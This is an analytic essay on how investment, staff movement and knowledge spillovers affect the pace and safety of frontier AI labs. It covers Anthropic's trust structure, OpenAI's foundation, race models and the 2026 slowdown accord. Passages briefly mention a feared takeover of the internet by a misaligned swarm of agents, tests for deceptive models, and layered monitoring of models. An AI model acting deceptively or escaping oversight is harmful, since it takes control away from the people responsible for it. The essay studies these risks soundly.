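Investors influence a lab mainly through the price they will pay for its shares and the conditions they attach to their money. Both usually favor growth, but investors can also lose money if a lab is careless. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people whose job is not to represent investors choose most or all of the directors, which limits investors' influence.

### Who funds the labs

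OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX raised roughly $350 billion from investors in 2026. On OpenAI's funding, 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relays a later figure from CNBC. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026) covers Anthropic's last private round.

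Anthropic and SpaceX have each held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its shares cost $83 each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, gives a valuation of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, which implies about $1.5 trillion at $83.

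| Company | Funding in 2026 | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private round, March | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| OpenAI | Private round, by 12 November | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | Last private round | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| Anthropic | IPO, November | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
| SpaceX | IPO, June | $75 billion | About $1.75 trillion sought |

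SpaceX's figures include its rocket and satellite businesses, so we can learn little from them about what investors think of its AI arm. OpenAI has put off its own IPO until at least 2027.

Google and Meta can fund their labs with profits from their other businesses. At the start of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told shareholders to expect $175–185 billion of capital spending that year. Meta forecast $115–135 billion, and Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, forecast about $200 billion. Much of this money goes into data centers and chips.

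Suppliers also invest in the labs that buy from them. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. At the IPO, seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's stock. Augment, a platform for trading private companies' shares, reports in its analysis *Anthropic's S-1* that three makers of memory chips, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, had joined an earlier funding round.

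Such deals can be very good for a chip maker. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends the money on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. If the lab couldn't have afforded the chips otherwise, the chip maker has in effect paid $3 billion for $10 billion of shares. The chip maker also has a strong interest in the lab buying more chips next year, and little reason to welcome a slowdown.

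### How funding becomes pressure for speed

Computing contracts are probably the most direct source of pressure. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $121 billion of that is for Google's cloud. The total equals about 11 years of revenue at Anthropic's end-of-October rate of $81 billion a year. The company can meet these commitments only if it grows or raises more money.

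Delaying a release is expensive when a lab's costs are fixed. For example, a hypothetical lab owes $90 billion for computing next year and has $30 billion of other costs. Its existing products will bring in $70 billion, and a new model will add $5 billion a month once it is released. If the lab releases the model at the start of January, it will make a $10 billion profit. If it tests the model for three more months, it will lose $15 billion in sales with no reduction in costs, leaving it with a $5 billion loss.

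A lab that rented its chips by the month could return some during the delay, but short-term capacity is expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the change mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

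Anthropic is not short of cash, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before the IPO. (Its reported net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year came from an accounting rule that counts a rise in the value of its convertible notes as a loss, and the notes rose in value with the company.) At the third quarter's rate of spending on computing, $131 billion would last more than three years, so Anthropic could afford a delay of a few months now. A delay would be harder to afford later if, for example, all its commitments fell due within ten years, because they would then cost about $90 billion a year.

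Investors can also make their money conditional. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones. If a milestone is a level of sales or computing use, a lab that slows down for more testing may have to wait for the money.

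Even without such conditions, a lab wants to look strong when it next needs funding. Suppose it has to raise $100 billion. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it sells 8% of the company, but if investors think it has fallen behind and value it at half as much, it has to sell 16%. Its existing owners lose the extra 8% for good, even if the lab catches up a month later. They therefore stand to lose the most from holding back a model when a funding round is about to start.

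Employees who own shares have interests similar to those of investors. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. A researcher with $20 million of shares could sell $2 million and keep $18 million. If a safety delay then cut the share price by 10%, the researcher would lose $1.8 million. But selling shares also makes employees less dependent on their employer, and a researcher with $2 million in cash can more easily resign in protest.

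Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of what the company thinks investors want to hear. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. It will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it treats other forms of pacing as worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares would be tempted to do that whatever it privately believed.

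### Investors who own several labs

Amazon and Google were set to own more than a quarter of Anthropic after the IPO, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026). Owning part of a direct rival should slightly weaken Google's reasons to race.

We can estimate the effect with Gan's formulas. Suppose Google owns 15% of Anthropic and both race against one other lab. A month's head start raises Google's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B, where B is the stake that every surviving lab keeps. But it also lowers Anthropic's chance by 0.8 points, and Google bears 15% of that loss, so Google's net gain is about 0.046B. Google's share of Anthropic also raises its expected payoff from 2B to 2.3B, which makes the gain smaller relative to what Google already expects. Google's racing hurdle therefore falls from 8.3% a month to about 6.7%.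 Anthropic's hurdle stays the same because it owns no part of Google.

An investment fund with shares in every lab would care even less about which one won, and it would suffer from a disaster at any of them. Coatue, for instance, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In theory, such a fund should want all its labs to slow down together, but it may not think the danger is large, and it may have promised its own investors a quick return. It also has little power over a lab whose founders control the votes.

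### Why investors might want more care

A lab that causes harm may have to pay for it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Eight state attorneys general had sued the company in October over harm to ChatGPT's users, and it faced more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press.

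Only a very large legal claim would matter financially to OpenAI, which is worth $1.25 trillion. A lawsuit with a 20% chance of costing it $5 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion, or 0.08% of its value. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.75% of a company's value, which for OpenAI would be about $34 billion. A court order that delayed its next model by a month could therefore hurt OpenAI far more than most fines.

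Investors have tolerated large legal costs before. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books. That month it also announced a $13 billion funding round at a $183 billion valuation. The case was about copyright rather than safety, but it suggests that a fast-growing lab can treat even a record settlement as an ordinary business expense.

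Insurers could press labs to be careful by charging more to those that take fewer precautions, or by refusing to cover them. This works only if the labs need the insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims. The $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle the authors' claims. An insurer that covers so little of the possible loss has little influence over how a lab tests its models.

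A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about the risks. In November Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which is roughly a doubling of the pace. It said that no current model had crossed that threshold and that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control. The warning gave outsiders important information, and shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. But a company can meet this duty by describing a danger accurately, without doing anything to reduce it. The warning also protects Anthropic, because a shareholder who has read it will find it harder to complain later.

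Business customers can take their money elsewhere, and Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over a year. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable model, along with customers' dislike of some other models, among the possible reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. Customers therefore seem to punish a lab for faults that affect them. A bank wants its data kept private and its AI agents to follow instructions, which gives a lab a commercial reason to work on some kinds of safety. But the bank has no special reason to pay extra for tests that mainly protect everyone else.

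An investor may also want a lab to be careful because this helps it keep top researchers, as the OpenAI investor who spoke to Curi did. This is one anonymous person's opinion, and the argument would no longer be convincing if the researchers stopped caring about safety or became easier to replace.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests gives directors a legal defense if they sacrifice profit for safety, but it doesn't specify how much to sacrifice.

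The company has divided control among several groups:

| Group | Main power | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None through its share |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None through their joint share, but each also owns ordinary shares |
| Employees other than founders | Vote on certain limited matters | None through these shares, though staff also own ordinary ones |
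| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of votes on general matters | Full |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost no votes | Full |

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two exceptions to the founders' control. If the seven founders can't reach a majority, their joint share votes the same way as the public's shares. They lose that share if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

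The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so a trustee who thought a release was dangerous could not forbid it. The trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which they might not manage before the release. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

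The four trustees in office in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. With their backgrounds, they would probably recognize a financial scandal sooner than a flaw in a test for deceptive models.

The structure protects Anthropic's leaders from a shareholder revolt, but not from a fall in the share price. Investors who dislike a delay can sell, and a lower price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. It also reduces the founders' wealth. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price of just over $97. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but they may still care how much those holdings are worth.

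Anthropic has done things that cost its shareholders money, such as putting about 5% of the company into a fund for public benefit. Its decision to delay a big training run may cost them more. But there is no public evidence that the trust forced that decision, or that it has ever used its power over the board to overrule investors. The trustees may have influenced the company in private, or may never have disagreed with its managers about anything important.

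### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI also has a public benefit corporation, with a nonprofit above it. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when the company carried out the restructuring that SoftBank's money depended on. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security.

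On paper, these powers go further than those of Anthropic's trust, because the committee can stop a particular model. But the foundation has a large financial interest in the company. It owned about 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring, and at the November 2026 valuation even a 20% stake would be worth $250 billion. It wants that money for charitable work, so it too would lose money if a profitable model were delayed. Nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they would have been checking decisions they had helped to make.

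OpenAI's nonprofit board once acted against investors' wishes, when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but staff and investors reversed the decision within five days. The restructuring gave the nonprofit clearer legal powers, but a board that used them would still need staff to stay and someone to pay for computing power. There is no public record of the safety committee stopping a release since the restructuring.

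Investors do pay attention to such arrangements. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and thought the filing could move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, a wider range than for any other item on its scorecard. PitchBook wanted to know whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. Both affect what a share is worth, whether or not they make the company safer.

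### Did the incidents of 2026 cost the labs money?

There is no clear evidence that break-ins or a public resignation lowered the labs' valuations. OpenAI's valuation rose by 47% between March and November despite the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had break-ins of its own and Coxon's public resignation, yet its IPO valued it about 54% higher than its last private round. Both valuations might have risen further without these events.

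Funding became harder to get in November. OpenAI had first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 金融界, though the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target* puts the target valuation at $1.5 trillion. After a sharp fall in AI shares, OpenAI cut its plans to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Nolan attributes the fall to fears of stricter regulation and closer scrutiny of data centers after the midterm elections, and to trouble at Nvidia, as well as older worries about AI safety. If the summer's incidents made regulation more likely, they may have indirectly lowered OpenAI's valuation, but nobody has separated this effect from the others.

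The clearest reported link between safety and funding is OpenAI's postponed IPO. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 and had a lot to do on safety and alignment first. If that was the real reason, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money from public investors on the scale of Anthropic's $81.3 billion. The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, thinks that rising costs, losses and unsettled markets also played a part. OpenAI was soon negotiating a large private round, so it was still looking for money to grow.

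The lawsuits are too recent to provide much evidence. OpenAI had raised its $15 billion before California sued. Anthropic's shares began trading three days after the suit and closed 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The case against OpenAI evidently didn't deter investors from buying shares in its closest rival, and some may have expected Anthropic to benefit.

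Private companies get a new valuation only every few months, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single incident. Anthropic's shares now have a new price every trading day. If one of its models causes harm, economists can compare the change in its share price with that of other AI companies. But a small drop could mean that investors thought the harm was minor, or that they expected someone else to pay for it.

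## Why do most models leave these flows out, and what happens when they are combined?

Researchers, know-how and money all move during the race. Gan's model of racing labs holds all three fixed, and most other race models let at most one vary. Modelers have several reasons for leaving these flows out, some better than others.

### Models built for patents and missiles

AI race models developed from models of patent races and arms races. A firm in a patent race keeps its work secret until it has an invention, and the patent then stops rivals from copying it. A state in an arms race rarely loses its weapons scientists to the enemy. In both cases, it is reasonable to treat each competitor as a single unit that doesn't exchange people or know-how with its rivals.

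Recent work on AI still follows these patterns. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma between two economies. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) traces its model of attack and defense to equations for opposing armies and to work by Intriligator and Brito (1984) on when an arms race stabilizes and when it keeps escalating.

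This ancestry explains why most models leave these flows out, but it is a weak justification for doing so. Pakes and Nitzan published their theory of researchers who take know-how to a rival in 1983, the same year Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues published their model of leapfrogging in patent races. Economists have had both ideas for more than forty years but have mostly studied them separately.

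### Why the flows are hard to add

To find an equilibrium, a modeler has to know who the players are and what each outcome is worth to them. Flows of researchers, know-how and investment change both while the race is under way. Researchers may leave to found a new lab, and a funding round may double what a lab can win or lose.

Modelers can handle changing payoffs by specifying a rule for how they change. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and both firms can change speed at any time. A changing list of players is harder to handle. A researcher who might leave is also making a choice, so a race among three labs with 200 key researchers each becomes a game with 603 players, not counting investors.

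Each flow also adds variables. Fudenberg and Koh use only three: the capability of each of two firms and the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. Even so, they had to add a special rule for strategies that change abruptly, because the same pair of strategies could otherwise lead to two different futures. A model of three labs, each with a capability, a staff and a bank balance, plus one shared level of safety, has ten variables. If each variable can take 20 values, going from three variables to ten raises the number of possible situations from 8,000 to about 10 trillion. A computer can approximate the solution of such a game, but nobody could check the reasoning by hand, which we could do for Gan's racing hurdle.

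Adding variables also often adds equilibria, and Fudenberg and Koh's small model already has several. In one of their illustrations, racing is the only one of the two patterns that is an equilibrium if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, and pacing is the only one if the rate is above 1. Between those values, both are equilibria. Competition between real labs may well have several equilibria too, since each lab's behavior depends on what it expects of the others. But a model with several equilibria can't predict which one will occur, so a modeler who wants a clear answer has a reason to keep the model simple.

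Models also leave these flows out because data is scarce. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses more than 460 million job records to follow AI workers among 16,000 American firms, yet says little is known about how AI knowledge spreads through job changes. It estimates that the productivity gains that spread with AI workers are two to three times those for other information technology workers. But productivity figures don't show what a recruit from OpenAI explained to a new employer. Labs also keep their best methods secret, so outsiders can't tell what know-how could have leaked.

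I find this reason the least convincing of the four. Leaving a flow out of a model is the same as setting it to zero, and the data support a rough guess better than they support zero. Modelers also include many things nobody has measured, such as how decisive the race is.

Researchers often compromise by solving a simple case without these flows and discussing the flows separately. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) holds rivals' strategies fixed and finds that AI developers invest too little, because a planner acting for society would value a small improvement in capability 17% more than the developer does. It leaves rivals' reactions and the spread of open-weight models to an appendix, so the main result doesn't account for them.

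### When one number can stand for a flow

The best defense of the simple models is that they often have a parameter that can represent a flow's effect, as decisiveness did for leaks in Gan's model.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, use a similar shortcut. In their model, a careful developer can reward another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff, which raises the other's speed by a fixed amount and lowers its own. It can also slow down a careless developer, but again slows itself down. These effects don't build up over time. That may be accurate for a loan of staff, but a researcher who moves permanently keeps contributing and may later persuade friends to follow.

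Other models include one flow properly. *GATE* (2025), for example, models investment across the whole economy. Investment buys computing power, which allows AI to automate more work, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. But it doesn't include rival labs deciding how careful to be.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the spread of know-how to a race between two countries. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying closes 10.6% of the gap in capability each month. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the leader gains 3 points of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 1 point, and copying closes 10% of the gap. When the gap is 20 points, copying adds 2 points a month, so both countries gain 3 and the gap stays at 20. If the leader slows to 2 points a month, the gap shrinks toward 10. The follower overtakes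 only if the leader gains less each month than the follower's own research adds.

Copying also affects how long a leader can stop before it loses its lead. In Gan's scenario the follower is six months behind, but it needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts completely, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Without copying, a follower moving at a steady speed would need only six. A model that left out copying would therefore still find that a leader loses its lead if it stops for long enough, but would halve the time this takes. Gan chose the rate of copying to fit the six and twelve months, which are judgments by the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't evidence of how fast know-how really spreads.

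The arms race in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also continues when advances leak. Each country in the model values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Suppose a country minds its rival's progress exactly as much as it values its own, and 60% of every advance leaks to the rival. An advance of 10 points then gives the rival 6, so it is worth 4 to the country rather than 10. The country has less reason to race, but it still races. The leak would stop it from racing only if it minded a rival's gain at least 1.67 times as much as it valued its own.

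Other results do change direction when these flows are included. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI research as a chain reaction in which each advance helps to produce further advances. If an advance leads to more than one other on average, progress sustains itself. In one scenario, no bloc of researchers could sustain the reaction alone, but transfers between the leading blocs raise the average to about 1.15. For example, each advance in one of two blocs might lead to an average of 0.8 further advances at home and 0.35 in the rival bloc. A model of either bloc alone would predict that progress dies away, while a model of both blocs and their transfers would predict a takeoff.

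A single number is usually enough to represent a flow that shrinks every lead in the same proportion. It can mislead us when the flow gets stronger as the lead grows, depends on how careful a lab is, or pushes the whole field past a tipping point. These exceptions are likely to matter in AI because researchers and investors are attracted to leaders, and some are attracted to careful labs.

### Models in which developers copy success

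Evolutionary game theory avoids some of the difficulties of equilibrium analysis by assuming that players copy others who are doing well, rather than work out their best choice. The modeler then calculates which behavior spreads.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built the basic evolutionary model of the AI race. Developers compete in pairs over multiple rounds for a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe ones move faster but risk losing everything in a disaster. A third strategy is to start out safe and then copy the rival's last move.

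Suppose the prize is 100, and unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones but have a 50% chance of disaster. The table gives a developer's payoff per unit of time in a short race, where the prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way.

| A developer's own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe developers split the prize, getting 50 each. An unsafe developer that faces a safe one always finishes first and gets the equivalent of 150 because it finishes sooner, but half the time it loses everything. Two unsafe developers get 37.5 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and because unsafe developers do better, others copy them.

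Whether regulation helps depends on the risk of disaster. In this model, when the risk is below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so being unsafe is better for the developers as a group. Above 78%, disasters are frequent enough that safe behavior spreads without regulation. Regulation helps when the risk is between these two levels. The results are much the same if a disaster also hurts the other developers in the race.

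If the prize is far away, earnings in each round matter more than winning, and developers may instead take more precautions than is good for them as a group. A regulator would therefore need to know roughly how long the race will last.

This approach plausibly explains how habits form. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also tended to copy their rivals, and an evolutionary model based on such responses reproduced their behavior. But a developer in Han and colleagues' model copies only a rival's attitude to safety. It gets none of the rival's technology, staff or money, and all developers start the next race from the same position, regardless of how the last one ended.

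### Well-connected developers

In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts developers on a network, where each competes with and copies only those it is linked to. The paper tests regular grids, where every developer has the same number of links, and networks where most developers have a few links and a small number of hubs have very many.

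Grids made hardly any difference, but networks with hubs made unsafe behavior much rarer in the short race, at risk levels where safety is better for everyone but unsafe behavior would otherwise spread. Hubs tended to be safe, and their neighbors copied them because taking part in many races gave hubs high total payoffs. Making a few hubs permanently safe strengthened the effect. In long races, one permanently safe developer out of a thousand, placed at the largest hub, was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where some risk-taking would have been better.

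This would be encouraging if a careful frontier lab could act as the hub, but the result depends on hubs earning higher payoffs because they have more links. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, as might happen if every link took resources to maintain. An average over a thousand developers may also be a poor guide to the frontier, which has about five leading American labs and a larger group of Chinese ones.

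The links in this model are also fixed, whereas real labs form new ones whenever they hire from each other. Li and colleagues cite research in which engineers who changed employers altered firms' technical direction. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest letting links change in future work. If developers could drop careless partners and link to careful ones, they would have an incentive to be careful so as to attract and keep partners.

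*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this idea by adding users and regulators. In the basic version, regulators always do better by cutting corners, because enforcement costs them money and users can't tell good regulators from bad. If users can see a regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI when the record is bad, regulators have a reason to enforce the rules, which gives developers a reason to obey them. Reputation can thus move money toward safety, although the reputation is the regulator's, not the lab's. The model still leaves out the movement of staff and know-how.

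### Booms and busts

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) does combine the movement of money and know-how in one model. The title refers to the long slumps in interest and funding that AI has been through before. The model is a network of related technologies, each with its own supply, demand and investment.

Demand for a technology grows until it reaches a ceiling, and the ceiling rises as related technologies develop. Better chips, for example, make better language models possible. When supply meets demand, investors put in more money, which creates more supply. Supply and investment shrink over time unless something renews them.

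Roman and Bertolotti first study each process alone. When only innovation spreads, more spreading is good, since slow-growing technologies that share a lot end up further ahead than fast-growing ones that share little. In a model of one technology with investment, the market is steady as long as investors respond mildly to success. If their response exceeds about 0.005 on the model's scale, investment repeatedly overshoots and then falls.

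Faster spread of innovation prolonged growth when it acted alone, but it causes instability when combined with investment. Studying the two separately would miss this effect. When investors respond at a rate of 0.001, a fifth of the level that causes cycles in a single technology, the network settles down if innovation also spreads at 0.001. If innovation spreads at 0.005, the network goes through irregular booms and busts that tend to get larger until demand collapses.

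Hubs make the financial instability start sooner, because a boom in a well-connected technology sets off booms in its neighbors. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, hubs spread safe behavior instead.

Roman and Bertolotti recommend slower investment and more sharing of knowledge. Faster spreading can cause the busts, but they argue that open standards also distribute links more evenly, and a network without dominant hubs can tolerate more spreading. They chose their numbers to illustrate possible patterns, and the closest match they offer to real boom-and-bust data is the trade in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether AI is near a bust.

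The model also has no labs, researchers or choices about safety. We can guess, for example, that a lab might hire safety researchers in a boom and dismiss them when funding runs out, but the model doesn't include this effect.

### An example with all three flows

The following invented example lets people, know-how and money move together. Two labs start level. One of them spends one month in every half-year on extra safety work, and its rival doesn't. Let x be the careful lab's lead in months, which is negative when it is behind. After each half-year, the new lead is

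x′ = (1 − d)x + 12(0.04x + c) − s

The formula has three parts:

- (1 − d)x is what remains of the old lead after know-how has spread, where d is the share lost. If the careful lab is behind, it is the one that catches up by copying.
- 12(0.04x + c) is the effect of money and talent. Each month of lead attracts enough of both to make the leader 4% faster and the other lab 4% slower. The careful lab's reputation gives it a similar advantage, c. (The 12 is there because making one lab 1% faster and the other 1% slower for six months moves them 0.12 months apart.)
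- s is the number of months spent on safety work, here 1.

Suppose first that c is 0.05. Through its reputation, the careful lab recovers 0.6 of the month it spends on safety, so after half a year it is 0.4 months behind. What happens next depends on how fast know-how spreads.

| Share of lead lost (d) | Pull of reputation (c) | Lead after 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 3 years | In the long run |
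|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −4.9 | The careful lab falls further and further behind |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.8 | It settles 3.3 months behind |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +2.4 | It pulls further and further ahead |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 | It settles 1.7 months ahead |

Two feedback loops produce these patterns. For every month of lead, the money and talent it attracts add 0.48 months, and copying removes d months. Any gap that opens between level labs keeps growing if d is below 0.48, but settles at a fixed size if d is above 0.48. When the labs start level, which one gets ahead depends on c, the strength of reputation's pull. The careful lab leads if c is more than about 0.083, because its reputation then gains it more than the month it spends on being careful.

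In Gan's two-country race, copying at 10.6% a month closes about 47% of a gap in half a year, almost exactly at this dividing line. The match is a coincidence between two made-up scenarios, and Gan's gap is in capability rather than months. Still, it suggests that we can't assume real labs are safely on one side of the line.

The relative speed of the flows therefore determines how far safety work sets a lab back. A lab that spends one extra month on safety at the start is 4.4 months worse off three years later if d is 0.2, but less than half a month worse off if d is 0.6.

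Falling behind may also be hard to reverse. Suppose the careful lab gives up its safety work after a year and so loses its good reputation. The gap gradually closes if d is 0.6. But if d is 0.2, the rival already attracts more money and talent than copying can make up for, so the gap keeps growing even though both labs are now equally careless.

With c at 0.05, a careful lab that starts with a two-month lead stays ahead indefinitely if d is 0.2, because its lead attracts enough money and talent to support the safety work. If d is 0.6, it loses the lead within two years. Fast-spreading know-how therefore hurts a careful lab that is ahead, although it helps one that is behind. A model that left out copying would get the direction of this result wrong, because it would show the careful leader staying in front.

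The example is greatly simplified. The rival never reacts, and the careful lab never changes its plans as its position changes. The careful lab's reputation is equally attractive whether it is winning or far behind, although investors might lose interest if it had no good products. The flows are also separate, whereas a real recruit brings know-how along. In reality, no gap could grow forever, because a lab that fell far enough behind would run out of money or change its strategy.

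The example's most important omission is the shared risk. It counts a month of safety work only as a month lost, when the work might prevent a disaster that would ruin both labs. Gan's model of racing labs gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In its baseline, when one of three labs delays by a month, the lower danger raises every lab's expected payoff by about 2.8%, but the delay reduces that lab's own payoff by about 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Suppose flows like those in the example act on the lost month during an 18-month takeoff, and the safety benefit stays the same. If d is 0.2, the lost month grows to 2.1 months and reduces the lab's payoff by about 5.2%, so the lab would refuse the delay. If d is 0.6, the lost month shrinks to 0.7 months and the reduction is about 1.7%, so the lab would accept.

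## Can labs agree to slow down while people, know-how and money keep moving?

A lab that would lose too much by slowing down alone might slow down if its rivals did too. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several labs said publicly that they wanted this. An agreement has to hold while researchers, know-how and money keep moving. Each of these movements can expose a lab that cheats or strengthen a lab that never signed.

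### From the open letter to the Accord

The employees' July letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. In September, Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, citing the speed of progress now that AI helps to build AI, and the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and he thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

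His plan has three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, as banks do with some of their supervisors.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps need partners. Altman and Musk soon backed him (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), as did Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

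Anthropic also delayed its next big training run. OpenAI published pretraining loss as a measure of progress that labs could share. (Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model.)

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees them all. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead,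 project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

The accord sets no penalties for companies that break it and no limit on how fast a lab develops models. As Gan points out, each lab therefore gains as much from speeding up as it did before signing.

### What happens when only some labs slow down?

Gan calculates what happens if just one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level that the common rule would set for all of them. Its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve, and most of it comes from the first lab's own cut. If its rivals did not slow down at all, the probability would still fall to about 61%.

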